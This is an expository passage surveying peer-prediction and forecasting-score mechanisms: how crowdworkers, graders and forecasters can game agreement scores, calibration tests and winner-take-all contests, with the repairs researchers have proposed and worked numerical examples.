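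Similar wording could also inflate the score. In the main tests, a GPT model rewrote each review in a standard format, removing style and summary, and Llama 2 then computed the probabilities. The data were 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common, and 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. When the score was computed without a summary, its average fell in every test that replaced a review with one about a different paper or restaurant, or deleted every second sentence.

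Lu and colleagues then replaced human reviews of the papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 500 comparisons each:

| Replacement by | Average loss without the abstract | Average loss with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 (standard deviation 19.3) | 9.2 (standard deviation 14.2) |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 (standard deviation 20.5) | 5.4 (standard deviation 14.7) |

The two columns use different scales, so the losses are best compared in standard deviations. For GPT-4, the average loss grew from 0.14 to 0.36 standard deviations when the model was also given the abstract. The changes in score were roughly bell-shaped, which implies that the human review scored higher in about 56% of comparisons without the abstract and 64% with it. That is enough to give an incentive on average, but a single review's score is weak evidence of that review's quality. The tests also assumed that human reviews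 were better than GPT-4's, and language models have improved a great deal since.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turns the method into a measure of how well language models review papers. It subtracts the score that the abstract would earn alone, to estimate how much a review adds to the abstract. The paper also tests two simple tricks, having a language model rephrase the review and padding every review with the same meaningless sentences. Both tricks significantly raised the marks GPT-4o gave when asked to grade reviews directly, but neither significantly raised the new score.

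In Lu and colleagues' tests, Bob's review was always a genuine human one, so they measured what Ann loses by slacking alone. They didn't test two reviewers working together, and they list more sophisticated manipulation as an open problem. If both reviewers agreed to complain about the same imaginary missing experiment, each review would help predict the other, and the complaint couldn't be predicted from the abstract. As with the graded essays, the scorer removes only the shortcuts it has specified, here the contents of the abstract and whatever the rewriting step strips out.

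### Workers who ask a language model

If workers all paste their tasks into the same chatbot, their reports can match without the workers agreeing on a feature. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of the workers on one platform used language models for a summarising task. The low-effort signal in this case is the model's answer, which the client can approximate by asking a model too. Zhang and colleagues group the tasks by the answer the client's model gives and apply correlated agreement within each group.

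The client's copy is imperfect, since a model may answer differently when asked again. Zhang and colleagues proved that honesty is approximately optimal against every strategy in their model if the client's answers account for nearly all of the link between the workers' model answers, and between those answers and the truth. They also showed that workers can sometimes exploit a link that remains. If, given the truth and the client's answer, the joint probability of some pair of model answers differs by $d$ from what independence would give, there is a setting in which two workers gain at least $8d^2$ by combining their own judgment with the model's answers. For instance, they might report "no" only when their own judgment and the model's answer are both "no".

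A weaker condition is enough against workers who do some tasks honestly and copy or guess the rest. After grouping, two honest workers' answers must be more strongly linked to each other than two model answers are, and more strongly than a model answer is to an honest one.

Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions with five language models on two sets of human judgments. One set contained 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. The strong condition generally failed, because even repeated answers from one model stayed linked after grouping by another answer from that model. The weak condition generally held if the client used the same model as the cheaters. When the client used a different model, the cheaters' answers often stayed clearly linked to the human ones. The client therefore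 has to guess which model the workers are using.

To test detection, they replaced some human workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. They then measured the chance that a genuine worker outscores a cheater, which is 0.5 for a useless score. For the three kinds of abusive comment, grouping raised this chance by only 0.01 or 0.02 over ordinary correlated agreement, to between 0.85 and 0.94. For the chatbot comparisons, it rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The mix of cheaters varied between trials, and the 10th percentile was 0.77 with grouping and 0.43 without it, so in some crowds cheaters outscored genuine workers more often than not under the ordinary score. The client also used GPT-4 in all of these trials.

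## Batches that mix kinds of task and borderline cases

Anyone who handles a batch, including the scorer, can usually see what kind of task each task is. The kind of task, unlike the first letter of an essay's title, is also a clue to the right answer, because "yes" is much more common for some kinds of question than for others.

### Reporting the type

Suppose half the tasks in a large batch are of type A, where "yes" is right 90% of the time, and half are of type B, where it is right 10% of the time. Ann and Bob can see the types, and each judges 80% of the tasks correctly, whatever the type. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, with penalty tasks drawn from the whole batch, they each earn an average of 0.18 per bonus task if they do the work and report honestly. If both skip the work and write "yes" for every A and "no" for every B, they each earn 0.5.

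Ann earned nothing by adopting the alphabet rule alone, but here she gains by reporting the type even if Bob is honest. His answers agree with the type on 74% of tasks, so she earns 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24. The type matches the true answer more often than her own conclusion does. If she looks at a type A task and concludes "no", the true answer is still "yes" with probability 69%, and Bob says "yes" with probability 62%. Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and an agent can gain by abandoning it without colluding.

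The scorer can prevent this by taking the penalty tasks from the same type as the bonus task:

| Ann | Bob | Penalty from the whole batch | Penalty from the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads | reads | 0.18 | 0.065 |
| reports the type | reads | 0.24 | 0 |
| reports the type | reports the type | 0.50 | 0 |

After reading "no" on a type A task, Ann still has a 62% chance of matching Bob if she says "yes". But Bob says "yes" to 74% of all type A tasks, so the expected penalty for saying "yes" is now larger than the expected reward, and "no" is her better report.

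This closes the exploit, but it also cuts honest workers' score by almost two-thirds, from 0.18 to 0.065. The other 0.115 came from honest answers' tendency to follow the type, which no longer earns credit. If looking at a task costs a worker one cent, the client now has to pay at least 15.4 cents per point to cover it, up from 5.6. For a type where "yes" is right 99% of the time, honest workers would score only 0.007, and the client would have to pay about $1.40 per point. Sorting tasks into finer types therefore removes more shortcuts but weakens the reward for honest work.

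This is Kong and Schoenebeck's conditional scoring, with the task's type as the low-effort signal. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) calls conditioning a partial solution to the problem of low-effort signals.

### A separate scoring table for each question

Someone who answers a list of questions about one café answers each kind of question only once. To calculate a penalty from questions of the same kind, the scorer would need reports about other cafés. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* instead calculates the penalty from the other questions on the list, and changes what counts as agreement.

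Correlated agreement fails when it is extended in the obvious way, by giving each question its own delta matrix and scoring both comparisons with the signs for the bonus question. In the paper's example with three yes/no questions, honest agents average about −0.08, while an agent who gives the same answer to everything averages about 0.15 against an honest peer. This happens because the signs show which pairs of answers occur more often than chance on the bonus question, but the penalty comes from questions where the answers have other frequencies.

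The repair compares the bonus question with the penalties that the scorer will actually use. For bonus question $b$ in a batch of $m$, the matrix is

$$\Delta_b(i,j)=P_b(i,j)-\frac{1}{(m-1)(m-2)}\sum_{t'\ne t''}P_{t'}(i)\,P_{t''}(j),$$

where $P_b(i,j)$ is the probability that the two agents see $i$ and $j$ on question $b$, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of other questions. The rest works as in correlated agreement: a pair of reports scores 1 if its entry is positive, and honest agents collect every positive entry and nothing else.

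In the running example, the matrix for a type A task is 0.33 for two "yes" answers, −0.15 for two "no" answers and −0.09 for each mixed pair. Only a double "yes" counts as agreement, since two "no" answers are rarer on this type than on two tasks from anywhere in the batch. For type B, the roles of "yes" and "no" are swapped. Honest agents average 0.33, while an agent who always says "yes" gets only 0.12 against an honest peer. That score is no longer exactly zero because the columns of the matrix needn't sum to zero.

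The mechanism is informed truthful if every matrix is symmetric and has no zero entries. If the scorer has to estimate the probabilities, the number of agents who must answer each question grows as

$$\frac{n\log(m/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

for $n$ possible answers and the same two tolerances as before. This rises with $n$ instead of $n^2$ because $q$ agents who answer the same question provide about $q^2$ pairs of reports. The scorer can also pool questions of the same type, and a hundred of them cut the required number of agents per question to about a tenth. A further version handles questions whose answers are linked, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine, by replacing the product in the formula with the joint probability.

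All these guarantees assume that an agent applies one rule to every question. Shnayder and colleagues had shown that this assumption loses no generality when tasks are identical, but *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* notes that their result may not carry over and leaves strategies that vary by question to future work. The assumption matters in the running example, where Ann earns 0.49 instead of 0.33 if she reports the type while Bob is honest, and they earn 0.75 if both report the type. A separate scoring table for each question thus doesn't prevent this exploit, but penalties within each type do.

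The paper tested the mechanism in a simulation based on users' reports to a maps platform. A task type was a combination of American region, kind of business and question, such as whether cafés in one state have free wifi. There were about 20,885 types, in 204 groups of roughly a hundred questions each. The simulation treated the recorded frequencies of answer pairs as the true distribution, and compared honest reporting with always saying "yes", always saying "no" and tossing a coin.

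With 80% of users honest and the rest following one of these strategies, honesty paid more in every group. Users also earned more when all of them were honest than any share of them could earn by switching to one of the strategies together. In the same tests, tossing a coin sometimes paid better than honesty under two earlier schemes that pay more for agreement on rare answers. But none of the three strategies depends on the question. A lazy user who knows the platform would more plausibly give each question its usual answer, and the simulation didn't include that strategy.

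### Agents who differ from one another

Agents can also differ in skill and in how they use the scale. With only two possible answers this does little harm, because any two agents who do better than guessing will tend to agree. With more answers, which pairs of answers are positively correlated can depend on the two agents. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a grader who uses only A and E. An A from this grader may be positively correlated with a B from an accurate grader, and the scorer should count the two as agreement.

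A class of 1,000 students has about 500,000 pairs, far too many to estimate a delta matrix for each. Agarwal and colleagues group agents into clusters by how they report and estimate one matrix for each pair of clusters, so ten clusters need only 55 matrices. Any pair of strategies can then outscore honest reporting by at most the sum of two errors, one from treating the members of a cluster as alike and one from estimating the matrices. More data reduces the estimation error but not the error from clustering.

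They measured the first error on eight sets of crowdsourced labels, each from between 10 and 766 workers. When the number of clusters was 15% of the number of workers, an average worker could gain less than 20% of the expected payment by misreporting. That is small enough to deter a worker who finds scheming a nuisance, but it isn't negligible. The clusters also include "contrarian" graders, who swap good and bad grades. The mechanism learns to reverse their reports and pays them for the information, whether they misunderstood the scale or swapped the grades on purpose.

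Agarwal and colleagues assume that the tasks are alike, while the paper on the mechanism for mixed questions assumes that the agents are alike. Both papers leave open the case in which tasks and agents both differ.

### When agents can see which tasks are hard

A scorer can group tasks by type of question but often doesn't know which tasks are difficult, while the agents may be able to tell at a glance. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard on every task is an equilibrium even when workers may treat each task differently, but only if no worker can identify a task on which their peers are likely to do worse than usual. This condition fails when workers can recognize difficult tasks, since their peers are likely to do worse on those.

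Suppose careful workers are right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, with "yes" and "no" equally common on both. Honest work then earns an expected score of 0.32 on an easy task and 0.02 on a hard one. If workers can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, they expect 0.17 per task, and a multiplier of 6 cents covers one cent of effort. If they can, the same multiplier pays about an eighth of a cent for a hard task, so they skip the work. To get the hard tasks done, the client would have to raise the multiplier to 50 cents on every task, which would pay 16 cents for each easy one.

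Workers who skip the hard tasks still have to write something, and may well use a default answer. If Ann and Bob both write "yes" on every hard task and are honest on the easy ones, they always match on the hard tasks. "Yes" now makes up 75% of their answers, so each of these matches earns 0.25, more than twelve times what they would earn by working on a hard task. The easy tasks still earn 0.32.

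This is also an equilibrium, and a small share of workers can start it. If a share $s$ of the other workers default to "yes" on hard tasks, Ann earns $0.25s$ on a hard task by doing the same and $0.02(1-s)$ by working. Defaulting earns her more once about 7% of them do it, even if working takes no effort. The alphabet rule needed 26%, and workers had to agree which letters meant "yes", whereas they don't need to agree on a default such as "not offensive".

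Research on effort that varies with difficulty covers parts of this problem. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes the same behaviour under flat pay. Platforms usually offer one price for every instance of a task, and workers may complete the easy instances and skip the laborious ones. In *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), each combination of worker and task has its own cost of effort, and the client learns what to pay from the workers' answers. But the model draws these costs independently, so two workers don't tend to skip the same tasks. In practice, hard tasks are usually hard for everyone, so workers tend to skip the same ones, and a shared default answer pays off only because of this overlap.

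*Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (2025) studies the reverse case, in which an evaluator knows whether a task is difficult and the agent doesn't. The agent works if it expects that to raise its chance of success by more than a threshold amount. The evaluator can buy a diagnosis of the agent's ability, but buying one can reveal something about the task. A client who hides difficulty from workers could similarly reveal it, for instance by offering more pay for some tasks.

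Recent peer prediction papers mostly assume that tasks are alike in advance, as Aznag and colleagues, Frongillo, and Witt and colleagues all do. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) defends using one strategy throughout on the grounds that agents have "no task-specific information to adapt to". This is doubtful for language models, which read each question before answering and can easily tell arithmetic from history.

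### Graded impressions and two possible answers

So far, every grader has found an essay either good or bad. In practice, graders form an impression somewhere on a scale and then have to choose one of two grades. Frongillo and colleagues model the impression as a real number,

$$X_i = Z + Z_i,$$

where $Z$ is the quality of the essay, which all its graders share, and $Z_i$ is the grader's own error. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher announces a cutoff $\tau$, and graders should report H (high) if their impression is above it and L (low) otherwise.

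Under the older theory, which has only two signals, output agreement with a cutoff of 0.1 looks sound. A grader whose impression is above the cutoff assigns a 64% probability to a peer's impression also being above it, and a grader whose impression is below the cutoff assigns a 69% probability to a peer's also being below it. But these figures are averages over all essays on the same side of the cutoff, including the excellent and the terrible ones.

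A grader with an impression of 0.11 should report H. But half of the variation in impressions is error, so her best guess of the peer's impression is half her own, or 0.055, which is below the cutoff. The chance that the peer's impression is above 0.1 is about 0.485, so she does better by reporting L.

Graders just above the cutoff therefore switch to L, which in effect raises the cutoff, and the graders just above the new one then have the same reason to switch. If a grader's peers use any cutoff $\tau$, the grader's best cutoff is $2\tau$. If all graders moved to their best cutoff each round, the cutoff would go from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 in five rounds, and the share of essays with an H would fall from 47% to about 1%. Frongillo and colleagues assume that only a small share of graders adjust at a time, which slows the change, but everyone still eventually says L. If the cutoff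 starts below zero, everyone eventually says H.

Let $G(\tau)$ be the chance that a peer's impression is below $\tau$ when the grader's own is exactly $\tau$. Under output agreement, a finite cutoff can be an equilibrium only if $G(\tau)=\tfrac12$, because the borderline grader must be indifferent. With normal distributions, this holds only at $\tau=0$. That equilibrium is unstable, meaning that even a slight error in setting the cutoff grows. Frongillo and colleagues argue that only stable equilibria are plausible in practice, since the teacher never knows the distribution exactly. The stable equilibria here are the two in which everyone gives the same grade.

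### What subtracting chance agreement changes

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score makes the common grade less attractive. With $F(\tau)$ for the overall share of impressions below the cutoff, the borderline grader is now indifferent when

$$G(\tau)=F(\tau).$$

With normal distributions, the only finite solution is still $\tau=0$, but it is now stable and the two constant strategies are unstable. At a cutoff of 0.1, a borderline grader expects a peer to report H with probability 0.484, compared with 0.472 for essays in general. H is therefore the better report, even though L is more likely to match the peer's report. As a result, the cutoff falls back towards zero.

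This prevents the collapse, but the teacher no longer chooses the standard for passing, because the payment rule determines it. Suppose she wants 80% of essays to pass and announces a cutoff of −1.19. A grader's best reply is always a cutoff about 27% as large as the one the others use. If every grader switched to the best reply each round, the share of passes would drop to 59%, then 52%, and approach 50%. The grades still contain information, since better essays pass more often.

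The *robust Bayesian truth serum*, which also asks each agent to predict how many others will report H, has the same stable cutoff in this model but approaches it more slowly.

Other distributions give the teacher a little more choice of cutoff. If quality is skewed, the cutoff settles towards the longer tail. If essays fall into clearly separated groups and graders make small errors, a cutoff between two groups can be stable, because few graders are near it. With two groups, even output agreement has a useful stable cutoff. With three groups, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score has two stable cutoffs, so the teacher can choose which gap separates L from H. The graders' impressions in these cases are close to the discrete signals of the older theory, but the teacher can't make the essays fall into groups.

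### Borderline answers under the determinant mechanism

Under Kong's determinant mechanism, too, graders can settle only on a cutoff where $G(\tau)=F(\tau)$. Frongillo and colleagues prove this for graders who apply one cutoff to all their tasks. If graders can consider the whole batch, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium, even at the stable cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0 and Ann's impressions of four essays are 10, −10, −10 and −1. Her honest grades are H, L, L, L. The second block then contains two equal grades, so she is certain to earn zero. She risks almost nothing by changing the last grade to H, because Bob will almost certainly agree with her about the first three essays. If he does, she earns 1 if he grades the fourth H and still earns zero if he grades it L. The chance that he grades it H is more than a quarter.

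With only two signals, this change gained her nothing on average, because the two L essays in the second block looked the same to her. With graded impressions, she knows which L essay is closer to the cutoff, so she can gain from the change. Separate shuffling hides the blocks from her but doesn't remove the gain. She still benefits from changing the grade if the fourth essay shares a block with either of the two terrible ones, which happens in two of the three possible splits.

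### Asking for more grades than the scorer needs

Correlated agreement can score grades on a finer scale, but Frongillo and colleagues find that it still doesn't let the teacher choose the cutoffs. They fix the table of ones and zeros in advance, because the correlations between grades change whenever the graders shift their cutoffs.

If only identical grades count as agreement and graders' errors are small enough, the cutoffs between three grades settle at $-c$ and $c$. With larger errors, the two cutoffs merge at zero and the middle grade disappears. Even accurate graders can stop using one of the end grades if they start from badly placed cutoffs, and the remaining cutoff then settles at zero. Each additional grade requires more accurate graders.

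Counting neighbouring grades as agreement makes the scale more robust, unless it has only three grades. The middle grade then agrees with every grade, so a grader who uses it always gains 1 on the bonus task and loses 1 on the penalty task, for a net score of zero. With four grades, graders keep using all four even when they make large errors. In the model above, the cutoffs settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73, and again the teacher cannot choose them.

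The repair uses the fact that there are now three cutoffs:

1. The teacher asks for one of four grades and pays for these by correlated agreement, with neighbouring grades counted as a match.
2. After the graders have settled on stable cutoffs, she converts the four grades into two at whichever cutoff she prefers.

About 70% of essays pass if she converts only the lowest grade to L, half if she converts the lowest two, and about 30% if she converts the lowest three. The conversion doesn't affect the payments, so it gives graders no new reason to misreport. She still can't choose exactly 80%, but a scale with more grades would offer more cutoffs.

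The evidence for this repair comes mainly from numerical calculations with normal distributions, so a skewed or clustered batch might need a different scoring table. The model also leaves out what graders know about an essay besides their impression of its quality. Frongillo and colleagues point out that even well-meaning graders see categories and differences in difficulty, and that these influence how they form their impressions.

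They also suggest treating effort as a reduction in a grader's error, and expect careless graders to be the ones who move the cutoff. Their formulas for output agreement support this. If every grader's error doubles, only a fifth of the variation in impressions comes from the essays, and a grader's best cutoff rises from twice the other graders' cutoff to five times it.

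## Whole-record scores when the right answers are known

A scorer can check a weather forecast the next day, or an exam answer against a key, without comparing it to anyone else's. If the scorer pays a proper score for each forecast and adds up the payments, each forecast affects only its own payment, so the forecaster does best by being honest every time. But many scorers instead judge the record by testing whether a set of forecasts is calibrated, giving a prize only to the best forecaster, or counting right answers. Under each of these methods, people can gain by reporting something they don't believe.

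### Calibration tests

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains after 70% of the forecasts of 70%, and likewise for every other number. The usual measure of how far a record falls short is the *expected calibration error*,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}\,\big|\hat p-p\big|,$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts, $n_p$ the number of times the forecaster said $p$, and $\hat p$ the share of those times that it rained.

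Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, show how to manipulate it with a sequence of three events. On day 1, rain is a coin flip. Day 2 is always dry, and it always rains on day 3. A forecaster who knows this should say 50%, 0% and 100%. But a single forecast of 50% always misses by half, because it either rains or it doesn't, so honesty gives an ECE of 1/6. The forecaster can get this down to zero by waiting to see what happens on day 1:

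| Day 1 | Forecasts for days 1, 2 and 3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 50%, 50%, 100% | rain, dry, rain |
| dry | 50%, 0%, 50% | dry, dry, rain |

Either way, there are two forecasts of 50%, and it rains after one of them. The record looks perfectly calibrated, although one forecast in three is deliberately false. A proper score such as the average squared error would penalize the false forecast, which doubles the error from 0.083 to 0.167.

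A forecaster who can delay corrections needs far fewer false forecasts. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, put all the coin-flip days first, then all the dry days, then all the rainy ones. With 100 days of each kind, suppose it rains on 54 of the coin-flip days. Saying 50% on eight of the dry days makes the frequency of rain one half across all the days forecast at 50%. On average, about eight false forecasts out of 300 are enough.

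### The gap between honest and strategic forecasts

Haghtalab and colleagues add up the error over the whole record instead of averaging it. Measured this way, the honest forecaster's error in the three-day example grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, while the strategic forecaster's stays at zero. They found a gap of this size for several other measures, including the *smooth calibration error*, which treats forecasts of 50% and 51% as nearly the same group:

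$$\sup_f\sum_{t=1}^T f(p_t)(x_t-p_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the forecast, $x_t$ is 1 for rain and 0 for dry, and $f$ ranges over all weights between −1 and 1 that change no faster than the forecast. Even when events are independent and none of them is close to certain, the honest forecaster's smooth error still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of $\log T$.

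Under ECE, a forecaster can score much better by ignoring the differences between events than by reporting honestly, even without seeing any outcomes, and the advantage per event doesn't shrink as the record grows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the events' true probabilities are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster never gives the same number twice, so ECE puts each forecast in its own group and compares it with a single outcome. The error is always at least 1/3 and averages 0.48. Someone who says 50% every time has an average error of only about 0.04 over 100 events, and less over more.

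Squared error has no such problem, but it can't replace a calibration test. A forecaster who says 50% for every coin flip is perfectly calibrated but still loses 0.25 each time, so the average error stays at 0.25 however long the record. Researchers therefore look for a measure that gives forecasters an incentive to be honest and is also *complete* (the average error goes to zero over a long record if forecasts are calibrated) and *sound* (it doesn't if they are miscalibrated).

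### Counting a random selection of days

Haghtalab and colleagues' repair includes each day with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the included days, and averages over all possible selections. A miss and its correction now cancel only if the selection includes both. With 100 coin flips, the average total errors are roughly:

| Forecaster | All days count | Random half of the days |
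|---|---|---|
| honest | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| corrects each miss at once | 0 | 2.8 |
| waits until the flips are over, then corrects the balance | 0 | 2.1 |

Correcting each miss immediately no longer helps, because the extra forecasts add as much random error as they remove. Waiting to correct still helps somewhat. This fits the guarantee that the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable. The constant is the same for every sequence and length, so the ratio can't exceed it however long the record grows.

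### A measure with no reward for lying

Hartline and colleagues removed the incentive completely for forecasters who must hand in all their forecasts before seeing any outcomes. Their measure splits the forecasts into two bins, those below a boundary $q$ and those at or above it. In each bin it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome, then squares the total. The final error is the average over all boundaries between 0 and 1:

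$$\mathbb E_q\left[\frac1{T^2}\Big(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\frac1{T^2}\Big(\sum_{r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the forecast and $y_t$ the outcome.

The proof uses the fact that variances of independent events add up. If the true probabilities are $p_t$, the expected squared total in a bin is

$$\Big(\sum (r_t-p_t)\Big)^2+\sum p_t(1-p_t).$$

The second term is bad luck. Every event falls into one of the two bins, so the bad luck adds up to the same amount however the forecaster places them. Only the first term depends on the forecasts, and honest forecasts make it zero. The standard squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in it, so bad luck counts for less in a big bin, which gives the forecaster a reason to merge groups.

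With the scattered probabilities from before and 100 events, honest forecasts now average 0.00241 and constant forecasts of 50% average 0.00250. The difference is small because always forecasting 50% is close to calibrated. The measure no longer rewards uninformative forecasts, but distinguishing them from informative ones still requires an accuracy score.

### Why forecasts made in sequence are harder

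The variance argument fails once later forecasts can respond to earlier outcomes. Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no complete and sound measure can then make honesty exactly optimal. The simplest case is a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose rain has an independent 50% chance on each of five days and is certain on the next five. With probability 1/32, the first five days are all dry. The honest record then has five forecasts of 50% with no rain, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% on the rainy days, the record has ten such forecasts and rain after exactly half of them. With enough days, a measure that can recognise calibration must give the second record a lower error, so the forecaster scores better by lying in this rare case. The general proof also covers measures that depend on order. It changes a calibrated record into a miscalibrated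 one a day at a time and shows that some single change must raise the error.

The unavoidable gain can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues bring it down in two steps:

1. The scorer subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from the calibration error and treats anything below zero as zero. An honest forecaster's ordinary bad luck then costs nothing, which leaves nothing to correct.
2. The scorer adds the average squared error with a small weight, so that a false forecast always has some cost.

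With the smooth calibration error, now averaged over the record, as the starting point, both the threshold and the weight can be $T^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2. For long enough records, an honest forecaster's expected error is then at most

$$1+\exp\!\big(-T^{1-2\alpha}/64\big)$$

times the lowest achievable. This is much closer than the constant factor of 2024, but the threshold makes the test less sensitive. With $\alpha=1/4$ and 10,000 forecasts, the threshold is 0.1, so calibration errors smaller than that show up only through the lightly weighted squared error.

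*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) examines measures based on the losses of people who act on the forecasts. These measures can be open to the same manipulation. Under one of them, U-calibration, the strategic forecaster's total error stays bounded on some sequences, while the honest forecaster's grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$.

### Contests with one winner

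Forecasting tournaments usually add up each forecaster's proper scores and award the prize to whoever has the highest total. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Bob says 90%. The score is $1-(y-x)^2$ for a forecast $y$ and an outcome $x$ of 1 or 0. If Ann says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins whenever it does happen, so by her estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected score falls by $(0.95-0.80)^2$, or 0.0225, but the prize depends only on who scores highest.

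Adding a third contestant can make it impossible to win by forecasting honestly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast 10%, 50% and 90% for an event whose true probability is 50%. The person who correctly says 50% can't win, because one of the others will always be closer to the outcome. That person would win half the time by saying 0% or 100% instead.

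Contestants do behave this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, held on the data-science platform Kaggle, said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the forecasts with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Whether more events help

Luck matters less in a longer contest. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that a forecaster who is 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. It also argues that organisers need to collect all forecasts in advance, because otherwise contestants who know the standings can forecast to protect a lead.

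But the best forecaster may have a reason to misreport. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, with a contest between one informed forecaster and others who know nothing and say 50%. Suppose there are 30 events, and the informed forecaster knows which outcome of each has an 80% chance. If she honestly forecasts 80%, she wins as long as no more than ten events go the unlikely way. If she instead forecasts 65%, halfway towards her rivals, she wins with up to twelve such upsets, which cuts her chance of losing from 2.6% to 0.3%.

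A contestant who is behind therefore wants a score that varies more, and one who is far ahead wants one that varies less. Monroe and colleagues proved that the leader's incentive doesn't weaken with more events, so even a very long contest may have no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest. They also found that two contestants stay close to their real beliefs when each has a chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure how good the other is. These conditions are more plausible in a contest of moderate length.

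### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly better than every other report. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, but once the other reports and the outcomes are fixed, the contest has only finitely many possible winners. Some reports must therefore do equally well.

Their alternative is the *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism*, or ELF. For a single event, it gives each of the $n$ forecasters a chance of winning equal to

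$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right),$$

where $R_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score under a proper rule with values between 0 and 1. These chances are never negative and they add up to 1. Ann can't affect the other forecasters' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score:

| Ann's forecast | Her chance of winning if the highest score wins | Her chance of winning under the lottery |
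|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

Honesty is strictly best for Ann whatever the others report, even if she thinks they know more than she does. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, as with the earlier lottery for a fixed prize.

But the lottery barely distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. If the true probability is 80%, Ann's forecast is exactly right, yet she beats Bob only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, for two forecasters and one event, no contest in a broad class of honest contests can pick the better forecaster more often without sometimes favouring the worse one. With $n$ forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, which is 2% in a field of 100. Averaging the chances over many events doesn't raise this limit.

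Their second mechanism holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. Honest reporting remains strictly best if forecasters also believe the events are independent.

The lotteries need a great many events to identify a good forecaster reliably, though. Suppose one forecaster out of 100 is perfect and the rest are as wrong as possible. The perfect one wins each lottery with probability 2%, and each of the others wins with probability just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has about two points on average, but about two of the other 99 will have four or more. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues proved that the necessary number of events grows in proportion to $n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of forecasters. If everyone is honest, choosing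 the highest total score needs a number that grows only in proportion to $\log n$. For 100 forecasters, a tolerance of 0.1 in average squared error and a 5% risk of failure, about 440,000 events are provably enough for the lotteries, and about 1,500 for the highest score. The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events.

They get back to $\log n$ by requiring only approximate honesty. Their contest also draws the winner at random, but each forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with their total score, so no single forecast changes it by much. Any report further than a chosen distance from a forecaster's real belief is then worse for that forecaster than some other report, whatever the competitors do.

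### Scoring forecasters against each other again

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has used either kind of random contest. Organisers don't want to draw winners by lot. WOMAC removes the randomness by scoring forecasts against an estimate of the event's probability instead of its outcome. To score Ann on an event, it uses all the other events to find the combination of her competitors' forecasts that best predicts outcomes. It then applies that combination to Ann's event and measures how far her forecast is from the resulting estimate.

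Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% loses 0.88 under squared error. If the combined forecast was 4%, the loss under WOMAC is 0.0004. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted people's performance on further questions better than ordinary scores did.

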